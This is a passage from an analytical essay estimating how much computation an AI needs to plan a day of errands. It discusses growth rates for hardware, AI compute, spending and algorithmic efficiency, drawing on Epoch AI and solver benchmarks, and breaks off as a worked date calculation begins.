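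Such working rarely divides neatly into scenarios, so it is easier to count all the tokens. A model with 10^11 active parameters that generates 50,000 tokens of working uses 10^16 FLOP, the same as 100 scenarios of 500 tokens each. The true figure is somewhat higher, because the model must also relate each new token to the earlier ones, and that work grows with the length of the text. Epoch AI estimated that the Nvidia chips in its study could together generate 20 billion tokens a second when each request had 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million when it had 128,000. A planner that rereads a month of someone's emails before arranging their day would therefore use far more computation than one that starts from a list.

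The number of tokens needed for a fixed level of ability has fallen quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models that each solved about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December 2025. Each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total price fell only about threefold. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the price of a given capability generally falls five- to tenfold a year, through both cheaper hardware and better models. It warns that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models trained to imitate larger ones, since these tend to be more brittle on other work.

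In the same article, Epoch AI responds to the philosopher Toby Ord, who compared the benefits of more reinforcement learning with those of more thinking time (test-time compute). His main evidence was a pair of charts of scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, which OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. Using 100 times as much test-time compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, while using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to about 66%. Since the gain from training was roughly half as large, Ord concluded that it would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the effect of 100 times as much thinking.

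At that rate, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning replaces only about a threefold increase in test-time compute, compared with 15-fold for all training in Hex. After 100 times as much reinforcement learning, the hypothetical planner that needed a million scenarios would need 100,000, compared with 4,400 at the Hex rate. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because reinforcement learning is only one part of how developers train a language model. Most of a model's information about shops, friends and lettuce comes from the earlier stage, when developers train it to predict text.

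Epoch AI agrees with Ord that thinking longer often seems more efficient than extra reinforcement learning, provided the model can solve the task that way at all. Its main objection is that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin. OpenAI left the numbers off the charts' horizontal axes, and the charts have few points from which to judge the slopes. The slope also depends on the training method. Epoch AI points to research in which one method of reinforcement learning gained more than twice as much as another from the same increase in compute, although at a much smaller scale than o1. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient at first, because it used such a small share of the total training compute.

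I find Epoch AI's objection to the number persuasive, but it doesn't affect Ord's broader point that much of the gain from this training comes from making longer reasoning useful.

 Some tasks were also out of reach before this training, however long the model thought, and for those no exchange rate exists.

Companies now spend much more on running models than they did when reasoning models first appeared. Models may be using more compute on the same task, or people may be giving them larger tasks, a distinction Redwood Research draws in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. Only the first raises the computation needed to plan the errands. In a related post, Redwood Research estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as the models have improved.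 This suggests that larger tasks are the main cause, at least for the software work that dominates METR's tests. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds, however, that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks has depended on more expensive models, even though the price of any fixed score has fallen fast.

### Matching the count to the planner

An estimator has to take the number of scenarios and the computation per scenario from the same kind of planner.

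| Planner and decision | Scenarios | Computation per scenario | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Hex agent, one move | 64 | 4 × 10^6 | 3 × 10^8 |
| Deep Blue, one move | 4 × 10^10 | 4 × 10^4 | 1.6 × 10^15 |
| Language model, twelve errands | 100 | 10^14 | 10^16 |
| Person, twelve errands, at Carlsmith's central rate | 100 | 6 × 10^15 | 6 × 10^17 |

Multiplying Deep Blue's number of scenarios by the language model's computation per scenario gives 4 × 10^24 FLOP for one afternoon of errands. That is 400 million times the language model's total, and at one doubling every two years it would delay the forecast by about 57 years. The opposite combination, 100 scenarios at 40,000 instructions each, gives four million instructions, which a computer from the 1980s could have executed in seconds. Both estimates are mistaken because they describe planners that don't exist. Deep Blue needed billions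 of positions because it evaluated each one crudely, and a planner can get by with 100 scenarios only if it chooses and evaluates them well.

A reasonable estimate is that a well-trained language model needs 10^16 FLOP to plan the errands, with a plausible range of 10^15 to 10^18. The low end corresponds to ten scenarios of 500 tokens, and the high end to 1,000 scenarios of 5,000 tokens. Performing 10^16 FLOP in a hundred seconds requires a machine that delivers 10^14 FLOP/s in practice, and its advertised speed may have to be many times higher.

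Any figure in this range is for running a planner that someone has already trained. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, treats training compute and test-time compute as separate inputs that together determine the share of tasks AI can do. A forecaster can similarly estimate when developers can afford to train a good enough planner and when users can afford to run it, then use the later date.

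## Choosing a growth rate for available compute

Published doubling times for computing power range from about five months to two years. The ten doublings in the date formula's first example would take a little over four years at the fastest rate and 20 years at the slowest. The rates differ because they describe different things that people call "compute".

### What the published rates measure

The oldest series counts transistors, the tiny switches inside a chip. In 1975 Gordon Moore, one of Intel's founders, predicted that the number on a chip would double every two years. This prediction, now called Moore's law, is about manufacturing, but planning depends on how much arithmetic a chip can do, and that can differ greatly between two chips with the same number of transistors.

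*Price-performance*, the computation a dollar of hardware buys, matters to someone with a fixed budget. The speed of the largest clusters, groups of chips that can work together on one job, limits the size of a single job. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) measured this speed by adding up the advertised speeds of the chips in each leading system. Training compute matters to developers of new models. The installed stock, all the world's AI chips combined, limits how many people can use planners at once.

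Most of the current rates come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) and the data behind it.

| Series | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip | 1.4× | 2 years | Forecast of 1975 | Moore's law |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Speed of the leading AI clusters | 2.5× | 9 months | 2019 to early 2025 | Pilz and colleagues |
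| Computing capacity of the largest single data centre | 3.3× | 7 months | August 2024 to May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Compute in the largest language-model training runs | 5× | 5.2 months | Since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| Installed stock of AI chips | 3.3× | 7 months | Since 2022 | Epoch AI |
| New AI computing power sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | Since 2024 | Epoch AI |

Some of these rates are much less certain than others. The figure for the largest data centre is based on ten data centres, each the largest of its time. When Epoch AI varied their sizes and dates within the likely errors, most of the results fell between 2.3× and 5.1× a year.

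The rate for the installed stock is probably already out of date because it includes the faster sales growth of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly sales of computing power were growing about 6× a year then and have grown 2.5× a year since. Most of the stock is recent, so if sales keep growing at 2.5× a year, the stock's growth will gradually fall to that rate too. Sales growth may have slowed further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. For a forecast that starts now, 2.5× is the safer choice. Epoch AI's longer series, which covers only Nvidia's chips, gives 2.3× a year since 2019.

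A growth rate for price-performance can be misleading if it is measured over a short period. From the start of 2023 to the middle of 2024, price-performance improved by only 6% a year, a doubling time of 12 years. Then buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and it roughly doubled in a year. The 49% in the table averages over both periods, and Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did at launch in 2016. That is also about 49% a year over nine years, although a comparison of two chips is weak evidence for a trend.

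### Which rate fits which planner

Suppose a household robot plans the twelve errands on its own computer. The rate to use is the growth in price-performance, because the household buys one machine, and other people's spending on data centres doesn't make that machine faster. At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, which is roughly 9 × 10^10 FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic that language models often use. A planner that needs 10^14 FLOP/s would take about $1,100 worth of chips at their advertised speed, or $11,000 worth if they delivered a tenth of it. Those amounts exclude the rest of the computer. The per-dollar figure is also an average that includes Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay to have them made, which a robot maker couldn't match.

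The robot also has to carry its power supply. According to Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, the Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs up to 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt. At a tenth of that efficiency, 10^14 FLOP/s takes about 700 watts. If the robot's battery held two kilowatt-hours (an illustrative figure), continuous planning would drain it in under three hours, even if the robot stood still. Rahman estimates that energy efficiency doubles every two years, slightly slower than price-performance, so the battery may still limit the robot after the chips become affordable.

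A robot that sends its queries to a data centre avoids both problems but has to share the hardware with other users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. At about 10^15 FLOP/s each, their combined peak speed is 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. If a billion people each asked for an errand plan of 10^16 FLOP, spread evenly over 24 hours, they would use less than 1% of that capacity. If they all asked at 8 a.m. and wanted an answer within 100 seconds, they would need five times as many chips.

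So the growth rate for a shared planner is growth in the stock divided by growth in use. If the stock grows 2.5-fold in a year while the number of people planning at the busiest time doubles, each person gets only 1.25 times as much computation as before. Companies already ration computation. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* explains that flat-rate subscriptions come with usage limits because a customer who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much.

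Growth in FLOP/s may understate growth in the capacity a shared planner can use, because memory often limits a language model's speed more than arithmetic does. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that index, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. One year of data is too little to establish a trend, but the difference is a reason to check the index before assuming that the FLOP/s rate applies.

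A company's own supply can also grow faster than the world's for a while. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's stock, and their computing power quadrupled each year while the stock tripled, they would have 40% of it after two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that, their computing power could grow little faster than the world's.

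If nobody has yet trained a good enough planner, the growth rate to use is the one for training runs, the fastest in the table. Pilz and colleagues attribute training compute's growth of about 4.2× a year to clusters getting three times as fast and runs getting 1.4 times as long each year. Runs can't keep lengthening at that rate, because a run that takes three months today would take more than seven years a decade from now, and its chips would be obsolete long before it finished.

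Developers have some room to enlarge their training runs without building new clusters. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company-owned clusters were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. A company that devoted a whole cluster to one run could gain about three doublings of compute, but only once, and it would have to give up the experiments and customers that use the rest of the cluster.

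### Better chips and bigger budgets

The fast rates in the table combine improving hardware with rising budgets. Dividing growth in computation by growth in cost separates the two:

leading clusters: 2.5 ÷ 1.9 = 1.3 times as much computation per dollar each year

largest training runs: 5 ÷ 3.5 = 1.4 times as much

The computing power sold worldwide grows 2.5× a year and price-performance grows 1.49×, so spending must be growing by 2.5 ÷ 1.49 = 1.68× a year. This is close to the growth in capital spending at the largest cloud companies, which has been 70% a year.

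Higher spending accounts for about 57% of the doublings in sales, 70% of those in leading clusters and 78% of those in training runs. A forecaster who extends the fivefold rate for training is therefore mostly predicting what companies will spend.

Pilz and colleagues report that the number of chips in the leading clusters and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 per year. The growth in chip speed overstates the growth in computation per dollar, because faster chips also cost more. The GB300 is about 200 times as powerful as the P100 but costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so a buyer with a fixed budget gets fewer of them.

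### How long spending can outpace the economy

Spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, Epoch AI estimates, or almost 1% of everything the world produces. Suppose it keeps growing by 70% a year while the world economy grows by 5% in money terms. Its share of the economy is then multiplied by 1.7 ÷ 1.05 = 1.62 each year:

after 5 years: 1% × 1.62^5 = 11%

after 10 years: 1% × 1.62^10 = 124%

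The second result is impossible, and the first would take a huge reallocation of the world's resources. Slower growth only postpones the problem. If spending grew by 20% a year, it would reach a tenth of world output in about 17 years and all of it in about 35. As a share of world output, spending can double only 3.3 more times before it reaches a tenth, and 6.6 times before it reaches the whole.

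Epoch AI says that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, fourfold annual growth in compute would require spending to more than double each year, which would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. AI might do that, but a forecaster who extends today's rates for twenty years to predict when a machine can plan someone's errands is assuming that it will.

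People disagree about whether money is already the limit. The Information calls capital, rather than computing hardware, the primary bottleneck. It combines an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of up to $50 billion per gigawatt of capacity with McKinsey's projection that data-centre demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, to get an investment of nearly $7 trillion. The present trend implies well over twice that, since spending that started at $1 trillion in 2026 and grew by 70% a year would total about $19 trillion by the end of 2030.

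Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth, using Anthropic as a test case. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI has since identified nearly $50 billion of debt funding the programme, about $34.5 billion for chips and $15.2 billion for five data centres. But most of the lenders wanted protection. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt up to a limit. Investors who lent without that guarantee, and who will be repaid after the others, charged 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%.

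This is good evidence about the next year or two, which is all Epoch AI claims for it. It is weaker evidence about a downturn, because Broadcom's business depends on demand for AI chips, and the guarantee would be needed just when that demand was falling. Some of the cheaper funding is also running out. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to draw on savings or outside money to keep increasing their spending.

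If annual spending stopped growing, available computing power would still grow, and the full slowdown would take several years. Suppose the stock has just tripled from one unit to three, so the year's purchases were two units. If the budget stays the same, price-performance improves by 49% a year, and no chips wear out, the next year's purchases are 2.98 units and the stock roughly doubles. It grows 1.74-fold the year after and 1.64-fold the year after that, with annual growth gradually approaching 1.49-fold.

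### Electricity, memory and factories

Pilz and colleagues expected electricity to be the main constraint. The power needed by leading clusters doubled every year from 2019 to 2025, while computation per watt improved by only 34% a year. If these trends continued, the leading cluster in June 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. They thought companies could probably obtain the chips and the money, but no existing industrial site uses close to that much power.

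The trend has held so far. xAI's Colossus, the leader in March 2025, drew about 300 megawatts. Doubling once a year from there gives about 950 megawatts by November 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest site that month, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, at 1,037 megawatts. Reaching 9 gigawatts would take 3.1 more doublings.

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* includes a December 2025 article arguing that power is less of a bottleneck in America than people think, and a study of how a 10-gigawatt training run could be divided among a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Splitting up a run helps where the local grid is the obstacle, but it doesn't reduce the total power needed. The total for all AI data centres was about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The world generates roughly 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average, so AI could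 double its power use about 3.5 times before it took a tenth of that. Even if AI's power use stopped growing, efficiency improvements would keep doubling the available computation about every two years.

Memory and chip factories limit how fast the supply of compute can grow over the next few years, but they don't cap the total number of doublings, because manufacturers can build more factories. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip's processor, as becoming a binding constraint. Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make about 70% of the world's DRAM, the broader category that includes high-bandwidth memory, and dominate production of that type. A shortage would severely limit planners built on language models, which depend heavily on fast memory.

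The 2030 projection by Pilz and colleagues requires a tenfold increase over the 200,000 chips in Colossus, or 3.3 doublings, which they considered achievable given past growth in production. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, rose by about 65% in a single quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000. But demand has grown faster than supply, and the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the early months of the year.

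### The limit from physics

The thermodynamic limit is much further away. If each operation erases only one bit, the limit allows 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s on the brain's 20 watts, or 3.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s per watt. That is 250 million times the H100's efficiency, so reaching it would take about 28 doublings, or 56 years at the present rate.

The practical number of doublings is below 28 because an ordinary chip erases many bits in each operation. If it erased a thousand, 18 doublings would remain. Transistors also need far more than the minimum energy to switch reliably, so engineers may run out of ways to improve them well before achieving all 18. Computers that avoid erasing bits could in principle pass the limit, but nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips. A twenty-year forecast depends less on the physical limit than on whether chipmakers can keep up their recent pace, and being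 far from the limit doesn't guarantee that they can.

### A short-range rate and a long-range rate

For the next three or four years, a forecaster should use the current growth rate of the series that the planner depends on, then check it against what companies are already building. Large data centres take about two years to build, so much of the capacity due to open soon is already visible in satellite photographs and building permits. For example, the computing capacity of the largest single site has been growing 3.3-fold a year, but Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger than the current leader, Colossus 2, until the second half of 2027. Two much larger sites should then open within a few months of each other and bring the record back to its trend.

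For later years, the rate should be growth in price-performance multiplied by growth in the economy, which assumes that spending on AI stays a constant share of output. The 49% annual improvement since 2023 may be too high because it comes from a boom, and Epoch AI elsewhere puts the historical improvement at about 30%. Pilz and colleagues cite a longer record, in which the fastest conventional supercomputer sped up by 45% a year from 1994 to 2023. Governments whose budgets rose slowly usually paid for these machines. If price-performance improves by 30% to 50% a year and the economy grows by 3% after inflation, available compute doubles every 1.6 to 2.4 years. The price of language model tokens has fallen faster than this, but partly because of better algorithms, which the date formula counts separately.

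For the home robot, the forecaster needs only the long-range rate, without the factor for economic growth unless households spend more on robots as they get richer. For a planner in a data centre, the forecaster also has to choose when to switch from the short-range rate to the long-range one. If spending keeps growing by 70% a year, it passes a tenth of world output in about 2031, so 2030 is a reasonable default for the switch. Suppose the planner needs ten doublings of the installed stock, and the number of people sharing it stays the same. Four years of growth at 2.5× a year give 5.3 doublings. The stock then doubles every two years, so the remaining 4.7 doublings take a little over nine years, for a total of about 13 years. The short-range rate alone would give less than eight years, and the long-range rate alone would give 20.

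## Choosing a growth rate for algorithmic efficiency

Estimates of how long algorithmic efficiency takes to double range from two months to more than ten years. A wrong rate can spoil a forecast, as it did in the well-known biological-anchors report of 2020.

To measure the rate, researchers fix a level of performance and compare how much computation an old and a new method need to reach it:

algorithmic gain = computation the old method needs ÷ computation the new method needs

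doubling time = years between the methods ÷ log2(gain)

Suppose planning the errands to a fixed standard took 10^18 FLOP with the best method of 2016 and takes 10^15 FLOP with the best method of 2026. Algorithmic efficiency would then have improved by a factor of 1,000, which means it doubled about ten times in ten years.

### Old and new chess programs

Chess programs have unusually long records, and their Elo ratings, which rise when a player wins, make them easy to compare. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that the best programs had gained around 50 Elo points a year for four decades, with hardware responsible for roughly half of the improvement, though the data were too noisy for a precise split. Across all six domains, algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware. If hardware doubles every two years, then algorithmic efficiency doubles every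 two to four years.

Later experiments separated the two causes by running programs at the speeds of computers from other eras. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), LessWrong contributor hippke had the chess program Stockfish 8 play 10,000 matches against older programs and slowed-down copies of itself. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's rating at 68 MIPS, about the speed of a 1994 desktop computer. By Moravec's estimate, Deep Blue needed 3 million MIPS, or 44,000 times as much. That is about 15 doublings of algorithmic efficiency in roughly two decades.

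This overstates normal progress, because Deep Blue got its strength from custom chips rather than efficient software. hippke estimated the gain over ordinary programs of the past at a factor of 100 to 1,000. The tests also imitated old computers by limiting the number of positions searched, but didn't reduce memory to match. Even so, the result weakens Moravec's argument from chess, which at 68 MIPS would imply that Kasparov used less than a millionth of his brainpower effectively.

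*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) reports that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. That is five doublings in eight years, or one every 1.6 years. Over the same period, the chess speed of processors costing under $1,000 rose about eightfold, or three doublings, so software supplied five of the eight doublings. Measured in Elo, software's share of the improvement was 50% to 70%, depending on which rating list was used for the total gain. All of these games were fast, at 30 seconds or less.

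The measured gain also depends on the level of play. To bring Stockfish 13 down to the level of Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, hippke had to cut its search 800-fold. Raising Rebel 6 to Stockfish 13's level would take much more than 800 times the computation, if it is possible at all, because each doubling helps a program less than the one before. At equal speed on modern hardware, Rebel 6 drew 18 of 1,911 games and won none.

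*How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) explains why the direction of the comparison matters. Programmers write software for the computers they have, so some of a new program's advantage appears only on new machines. Comparing programs at the new level of play includes this part of the advantage, while comparing them at the old level mostly leaves it out. A forecaster should therefore measure progress at the level the target requires. For errands, this is the level of an ordinary resident, which may be far below the best anyone can achieve.

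### Solvers for logic and scheduling

A *SAT solver* looks for a combination of true and false values that satisfies a list of logical conditions. Planning programs can use one by writing "there is a valid plan of twelve steps" as such a list. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared progress in solvers with progress in hardware. It tested three solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a computer from 1999, and three solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a computer from 2019. Each solver attempted 200 problems, with 15 minutes per problem.

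The new solvers on the old computer solved 46.8% of the problems on average, and the old solvers on the new computer solved 40.0%. Each of these two teams solved 124 problems in total, counting a problem as solved if at least one member solved it. The new solvers on the new computer averaged 95.5%, and the old solvers on the old computer averaged 26.3%.

So two decades of software progress were worth at least as much as two decades of hardware progress, but the hardware gain was smaller than that suggests, because the researchers used only solvers that run on a single processor core, and single cores have sped up much less than whole chips. In tests of other software on similar machines, the hardware gain was about 20-fold. If it was the same here, SAT software doubled in efficiency only about every four to five years.

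MapleSat19, which won the 2019 SAT Race, solved the most problems on the new computer but the fewest of the three new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it to modern machines.

Those hardware tests come from Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*. *Linear programming* finds the best quantities within a set of limits, such as how much of each product a factory should make. *Mixed-integer programming* adds whole-number choices, including yes-or-no ones. The errands fit this form because each possible trip between two stops is a yes-or-no choice and opening hours set limits. Koch and colleagues compared the fastest solver from each era on each problem and found that algorithms had become about nine times faster for linear programming and 50 times faster for mixed-integer programming.

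These averages leave out the 149 problems in a standard collection that no old solver could finish, even with 24 hours for each on a modern computer. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which summarises this research, reports that new solvers took 104 seconds on average for problems that had previously needed more than a day.

Older measurements of mixed-integer solvers show much faster progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports a doubling every 13 months for 21 years on fixed hardware. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold gain from software between 1991 and 2015. Both series include the 1990s, when developers may have had more easy improvements left.

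| Software | Period | Gain from software | Doubling time | Software's share of all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 3 to Stockfish 13 | 2013 to 2021 | 32× | 1.6 years | 63% |
| SAT solvers | About 2000 to 2019 | Roughly 20× | 4 to 5 years | About half |
| Linear programming | 2001 to 2020 | 9× | 6 years | 42% |
| Mixed-integer programming | 2001 to 2020 | 50× | 3.4 years | 57% |
| Mixed-integer programming | 1991 to 2015 | 780,000× | 1.2 years | About half |

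The shares vary much less than the doubling times because "hardware" means different things in different rows. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* compares its software gain with a 570,000-fold hardware gain from 1993 to 2015, whereas Koch and colleagues measured only a 20-fold hardware gain in the two decades after 2001. The common claim that software improves as fast as hardware is therefore too vague to use in the date formula.

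The record probably overstates progress, because, as Grace warns, people tend to write about the algorithms that improved. She recommends giving more weight to competitions planned before anyone knew the results. In SAT competitions, performance rose by only 5% to 15% a year, which is a doubling every 5 to 14 years. MIT's *How quickly do algorithms improve?* covers 113 families of algorithms, which improved at enormously different rates. Progress has been slow on ordering errands, for example, where Held and Karp's method still has close to the best worst-case guarantee of any known exact method.

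### Language models

For language models, most researchers measure the computation needed for training. Ho and colleagues (2024) collected results on how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted the next word in standard collections of text. They fitted an equation in which a model's error depends on its size, the amount of training data and the year. They estimated that the training compute needed for a fixed level of error halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is a gain of 2.8× a year.

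Extended over nine years, this rate gives a 22,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues point out that their data don't directly show even a 10,000-fold gain, partly because nobody in 2014 trained a model with enough computation to make the comparison. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* reaches a similar rate, about 3.5× a year, from the lengths of tasks that models can complete.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses tests of ability instead of word prediction. It combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale, which allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. It estimates algorithmic progress at about 6× a year, higher than the 2024 estimate, with a wide range of uncertainty. Some difference is to be expected because the 2024 estimate covers only the first stage of training. It excludes later improvements,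 such as training models to reason step by step, which can raise benchmark scores a great deal.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published Grace's report, estimates a much higher rate of 16× to 60× a year for *catch-up* progress. This is the fall in the computation needed to match an ability that an earlier model had. Catching up is easier than leading, since later developers know the goal is achievable and can train small models on the answers of large ones. Because models trained this way tend to be brittle, the rate could overstate progress in planning.

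| Estimate | Gain per year | Doubling time | Gain after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8× | 8 months | 180× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 4.6 months | 7,800× |
| MIRI, low | 16× | 3 months | 1 million× |
| MIRI, high | 60× | 2 months | 780 million× |

Once a good enough planner exists, the catch-up rate is relevant to estimating when a household could afford a smaller one. It doesn't help predict when someone will build the first. Extrapolating it over many years is also risky. At the highest rate, a planner that needs 10^16 FLOP today would need about 10^7 after five years, less than a model with ten million parameters uses for a single token.

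Some of the disagreement also arises because gains such as the transformer's look larger in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that steady growth in compute may explain most of the apparent algorithmic progress. If so, progress would slow when compute growth does, and a small planner in a household robot would gain less than a large one in a data centre.

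### What falling prices include

Prices for using AI models are useful because they reflect the computation needed to run a model, which training estimates leave out. But Epoch AI's estimate that prices fall five- to tenfold a year already includes the effect of cheaper hardware, so a forecaster who uses it as the algorithmic rate and then adds a hardware rate counts hardware improvements twice.

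Suppose the errand planner has to become about 1,000 times cheaper, which takes ten doublings. A fivefold annual fall in price gives 2.3 doublings a year, so the wait is 4.3 years. Adding the 49% annual improvement in price-performance on top would shorten it to 3.5 years, which is wrong by most of a year. The correct way to isolate the algorithms is to divide:

5 ÷ 1.49 = 3.4 and 10 ÷ 1.49 = 6.7

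So the price trend implies an algorithmic gain of 3.4× to 6.7× a year, if companies' profit margins haven't changed. If competition has reduced those margins, the true gain is smaller.

It is less clear whether finished work is getting cheaper too, because people are also giving models larger tasks. The errands don't get harder each year, so the price of a fixed capability is the better guide for them.

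The price should still be for a completed plan, since some attempts fail:

price per completed task = price per attempt ÷ success rate

If an attempt costs one cent and succeeds 20% of the time, a successful plan costs five cents on average. With a model that costs two cents per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, a successful plan costs half as much, 2.5 cents. This assumes that the user can tell that a plan has failed before following it. With errands, the user may find out only while following the plan, for example by arriving at the vet when it is closed.

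### Why speed buys little depth

A planner that searches every sequence needs K^N evaluations, so making it S times faster increases its planning depth by only:

extra steps = log2(S) ÷ log2(K)

Chess has a branching factor of about 35, so looking one half-move further takes log2(35) = 5.1 doublings in speed. A program that is 1,000 times faster can therefore look almost two half-moves further, or about one move by each player. At one doubling every two years, each extra half-move takes over ten years.

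Real chess programs do better. Grace cites an estimate that searching one half-move deeper takes a sixfold increase in speed, or 2.6 doublings. Ideal alpha-beta pruning would give almost the same figure, since it reduces the effective branching factor from 35 to its square root, 5.9.

Lowering the branching factor saves more computation the deeper the search goes. Reducing it from 35 to 6 cuts the work by a factor of about 1,160 at a depth of four half-moves and 1.3 million at a depth of eight. No single multiplier can describe this saving, so the date formula handles it badly. Koch and colleagues found that the biggest speed-ups in mixed-integer programming came from searching fewer possibilities. In one problem, the number of branches examined fell from 28,354 to one, and the time fell from 32 hours to under three seconds. Hardware accounts for only a factor of about 20 in that 44,000-fold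 speed-up.

Planning four errands ahead instead of three raises the number of sequences from 1,320 to 11,880, which takes 3.2 doublings. Going from three errands to all twelve takes 18.5 doublings. But if a planner learned to narrow each choice to the two most promising stops, it would compare only 2,048 complete orders, since the last stop leaves no choice. That saves nearly 18 doublings compared with trying every order, though the planner might discard the best one.

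A planner that considers only 100 scenarios has already made most of this saving, so a forecaster who starts with 100 scenarios shouldn't expect a similar jump and should look for reductions in the computation per scenario instead.

### From cheaper training to cheaper planning

The best-known estimates for language models cover training compute, but the errands requirement is for compute at test time. How much of the training gain carries over depends on where it comes from. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Running the model takes about 2 × N FLOP per token, regardless of how much data it was trained on.

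Suppose a new method reaches the same performance with half the parameters and half the data. Training compute falls fourfold, but the compute needed to write out each errand scenario only halves. More generally, if a training gain is split evenly between parameters and data, the gain at test time is its square root. A training gain of 2.8× a year then gives 1.7× a year at test time, and 6× gives 2.4×.

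The split may be less favourable than that. Ho and colleagues (2024) attributed 17% of the improvement between a 2012 model and GPT-3 to using data more efficiently and only 2% to using parameters more efficiently. The rest came from larger models and more data. Gains in data efficiency don't directly reduce the computation needed to produce a plan. But developers can use some of those gains by training a smaller model for longer, which takes more computation during training but less for every plan.

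Other gains appear only at test time. For example, GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini with far fewer reasoning tokens. Estimates based on word prediction cannot measure such gains, but the price trend includes them, which may be why it implies faster progress than the square-root calculation does.

### A rate for the errands

For a planner built on a language model, 3× a year is a reasonable rate until about 2030, with a plausible range of 1.7× to 6×. The low end is the square root of the 2024 training estimate, and the high end is near the top of the range estimated from prices after removing the effect of hardware improvements. At 3× a year, algorithms contribute about 1.6 doublings a year, more than price-performance does.

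This pace probably depends on fast growth in compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models algorithmic progress as proportional to growth in experimental compute. If that growth fell from 1.3 doublings a year (2.5×) to one every two years, algorithmic progress would fall from 1.6 doublings a year to about 0.6, or one every 20 months. That is slightly faster than Grace's historical range of one doubling every two to four years, so a doubling time of two years is a sensible default after 2030. The model leaves out the possibility that AI systems will do much of the research, which could keep progress fast even if compute growth slowed.

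A planner built on conventional search should get a slower rate from the start, such as one doubling every two to four years. Many household planners will probably combine a language model that predicts how long lunch will last with a solver that puts the stops in order. These should get the language model's rate, because a solver can already order twelve stops in less than a millisecond.

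## Working out a date and testing its assumptions

We can now apply the date formula to the twelve errands, with inputs chosen for illustration. The planner has 60 seconds and runs on one chip that delivers 10^15 FLOP/s. As before, the language model uses 10^14 FLOP to write out one day.

### Two dates for the same errands

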